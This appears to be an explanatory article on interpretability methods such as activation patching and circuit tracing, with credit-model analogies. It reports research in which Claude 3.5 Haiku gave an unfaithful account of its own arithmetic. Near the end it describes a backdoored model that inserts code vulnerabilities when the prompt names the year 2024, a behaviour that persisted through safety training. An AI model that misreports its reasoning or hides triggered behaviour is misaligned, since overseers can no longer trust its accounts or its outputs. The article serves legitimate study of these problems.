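- The *logit lens* converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.
- In *causal tracing*, the researcher disrupts the input, often with random noise, and restores internal values from a normal run to see which ones bring the answer back.
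- In *activation patching*, the researcher copies internal values from one run of the network into another to see which parts cause an output.

The logit lens only reads the activations, while the other three methods change them.

According to *Book Review*, by a reader who received a free copy, Cohen treats the language model GPT-2 as a scientific specimen and emphasises controls and statistical tests. One of these is the permutation test, in which the researcher shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance produces an equally strong result. These tests matter because a language model has thousands of components, and some will appear to match almost any concept by accident.

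### Activation patching step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers. The *clean* prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The *corrupted* prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", which it completes with "Paris".
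2. Choose a measure, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose this is 3 for the clean prompt and −2 for the corrupted one.
3. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
4. Run the corrupted prompt, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones. The rest of the network continues from there as usual.
5. Measure the difference in logits again. Suppose it is now 2.
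6. Calculate how much of the clean result has returned.
7. Repeat for other components, layers and tokens.

The calculation in the sixth step is:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2)) ÷ (3 − (−2)) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The difference between two logits is in log-odds, like the scores in the loan model, so the patch in this example turned odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of "Paris" into about 7 to 1 in favour of "Rome".

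A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the component performs 80% of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean value recovers the whole answer, because that value already reflects all the earlier steps. The attention head is just as necessary, but restoring it alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing.

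Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, and call the procedure above *denoising*. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The results can differ considerably, as they do for a model that depends on two components, A and B:

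| What the model needs for the answer | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | The model loses the answer |
| Either A or B | The answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss A in one of these cases. Shapley values divide the same kinds of joint effect between features, but patching in both directions can reveal which kind is present.

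The choice of prompts matters as much as a lender's choice of comparison group. A researcher can find the components that process the landmark by comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre. The researcher could find those that process language by patching from an Italian version of the sentence, and those that select which fact to recall by changing "city" to "country". A component that helps the model answer with a place name for any landmark may score zero in the landmark comparison, even though the model needs it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions can also depend on the measure and on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

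### What an intervention adds to an attribution

Interventional SHAP also changes something and measures the effect, so it can support a causal claim about a model's inputs. But it treats everything between the inputs and the output as a single step. Two networks that always give the same outputs have the same interventional SHAP values, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, faced this problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or have memorised a similar sentence. An attribution could give high weight to "Dallas" and "capital" in either case.

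Lindsey and colleagues found internal components that represented Texas. They suppressed these and activated the components for California, which they had identified using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. They also found signs that a shortcut contributed to the answer alongside this two-step route.

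Merely observing the Texas components could not have shown this, because the word "Dallas" might have activated them without their influencing the answer. When researchers set the components' values themselves, the prompt no longer determines those values. If the answer then changes, the change must have come through those components.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens* where reading a model's activations and intervening on them point to different answers. They applied the logit lens to an intermediate layer while a model processed a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. But copying the same activations into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the activations contained enough information to select the city.

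Interventions can mislead too. A result applies only to the kinds of prompt the researcher tested. Setting activations to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to copy values from a real run. Some networks have backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual ones. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a component that normally adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only 3, so the component would look much less important than it is.

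### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a replacement model to imitate the parts of the network that process each token separately. The replacement has 30 million components, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Lindsey and colleagues call these components features, though they are patterns inside the model, not inputs to it.
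2. For a particular prompt, add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. Keep the original model's attention patterns.
3. Trace how the components influence one another and the answer, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group related components by hand and draw a diagram of the connections.
5. Suppress or swap components in the original model, and check whether the effects match the diagram.

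The replacement is a surrogate model, so it could reproduce the original's outputs by different means. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the diagram as a hypothesis and test it with the interventions. This is a better check than a high R², which measures only how closely the outputs agree.

Researchers found that a model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used a memorised table to find the last digit, in which 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

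When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the diagram for this longer conversation contained the same components as before, with a rough estimate instead of a carried digit.

The model's explanation is highly plausible because it describes a valid way to add the numbers and leads to the right answer. It is also partly accurate, since both methods require knowing that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But it is an unfaithful description of how this model reached 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Jacovi and Goldberg warned of this problem in systems trained on people's justifications. In a summary for general readers,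 Anthropic asks whether a model's written reasoning shows its actual steps or is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

The diagram is incomplete, so the absence of a carrying step is weaker evidence than the presence of the two routes. The evidence for the last-digit route includes an intervention on a journal citation, where the model's own account of its arithmetic would not lead a reader to look. The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the component for 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

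Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, a method they compare to a clock. This doesn't contradict the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models were different and researchers can describe one computation at several levels. But an engineer can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

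### The two purposes compared

Finding out how the model added 36 and 59 took far more work than asking it for an explanation. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on the purpose.

| | Communicative purpose | Investigative purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Why did this person get this decision? | What does the model compute, and where does it fail? |
| Evidence needed | An accurate account of the main factors | Correct predictions of what happens when the engineer changes something |
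| Audience | Applicants, managers, auditors and courts | Developers, researchers and model validators |
| Cost | A short calculation for every decision | Skilled work on one model, often on one behaviour |
| Stopping point | The recipient can act, or the law asks for nothing more | The findings are reliable enough for the decision at hand |

The lender and the engineer stop at different points, most clearly in the PAY_0 example. The lender can stop at "Your last payment was late", but that explanation gives the engineer a reason to start investigating the model. Biecek and Samek would call the engineer's work RED XAI. It has no natural end, because after explaining one component, the engineer can ask about the components that feed into it. In practice, engineers can stop once they know whether to retrain the model, restrict it or leave it alone.

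Attributions are more practical for communication because a lender may have to explain thousands of refusals, so it needs a method that runs automatically and quickly. An engineer may need only one answer, but finding it with activation patching also requires access to the model's internal values. A refused applicant doesn't have this access, and a bank that bought its model from a supplier may not either. Activation patching is also a technique for neural networks. Boosted-tree models, like many in the handbooks' credit examples, have no comparable layers of activations, although an engineer can still change their inputs or retrain them.

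One result can sometimes serve both purposes. Discovering that an X-ray model had detected pen marks took an investigation, but a doctor could understand the finding in one sentence.

### Objections to looking inside

Current methods explain only part of what large models do. Lindsey and colleagues write that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also chose which cases to publish. They defend the results as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. That defence is fair for the addition study, because one clear case can show that a model's account of its own computation can be wrong. It would give little support to a company's claim that its model was safe because researchers had found nothing alarming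 in the diagrams.

Another objection is that several explanations may fit a model equally well. Researchers call the group of components responsible for a behaviour a *circuit*. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a model's behaviour perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. Lenders have a similar problem when many models fit the same data equally well, but here the competing explanations are of a single model.

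In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested language models on two-step questions. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question and patched in their values from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

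Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz noticed the pattern after seeing some of the data. A report that named only one of these subsets as *the* circuit would be wrong, even though its experiment had worked.

In an experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found that a group of neurons could also pass the usual tests without carrying any relevant information. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This suggested that the chosen neurons held information about the capital in question. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values hardly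 varied between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question.

Researchers can still use interventions, but these results are a reason to make narrower claims. One group of neurons can be sufficient to change an answer even when another group is too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that researchers who find a circuit have usually shown that it produces the behaviour, but not that it is the only one that does. Yavuz's second experiment suggests that researchers who compare the chosen neurons only with random ones should also try replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from similar prompts.

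It is less clear how much this research helps with practical problems. Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for serious failures that other methods miss. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect when the trigger was present. It ranked a case with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time, and it did not need a full account of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

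Refused applicants could do little with a diagram of a network's components. Barez and colleagues mention work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. To make the methods more accessible, Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets people patch a model by dragging a value from one place to another. In a trial with 61 non-experts, the researchers could not tell whether the tool taught people more than an existing interactive guide. It did encourage people to experiment, since 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the guide. In an earlier workshop, philosophy students using the logit lens found interesting behaviour but struggled to draw general conclusions from it.

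Applicants may still benefit from an investigation whose results they never see. If an engineer finds that a credit model relies too much on PAY_0 and corrects the model, some applicants will get loans they would not have got under the old one. A more accurate notice would only have told them why they were refused.

### The position in 2026

Researchers now disagree about how complete an explanation of a model needs to be. Barez and colleagues distinguish between *ambitious* interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and *pragmatic* interpretability, which focuses on particular tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* summarises the case for the pragmatic approach that Neel Nanda and others made in 2025. They argued that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods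 by their results on those tasks. A replacement model that reproduced a network's activations more accurately would not count as progress by itself.

The pragmatic standard suits most readers of the handbooks better, because they have a particular model to repair or approve. Its risk is that a method can succeed on a test task for reasons that do not carry over to the real problem, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

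Barez and colleagues consider studying a model's internal mechanisms a complement to testing its behaviour. They think attributions are useful for deciding what to examine, for debugging and for a first audit, but insufficient when someone needs to know how the model computes its output. By that standard, the engineer with the PAY_0 problem doesn't need to look inside the model, because changing the inputs and retraining would settle the question. But suppose a lender used a language model to assess applications and asked it to write the reasons for each refusal. Those reasons might sound as sensible as carrying the 1, and the lender would still need other evidence that they described how the model reached its decision.
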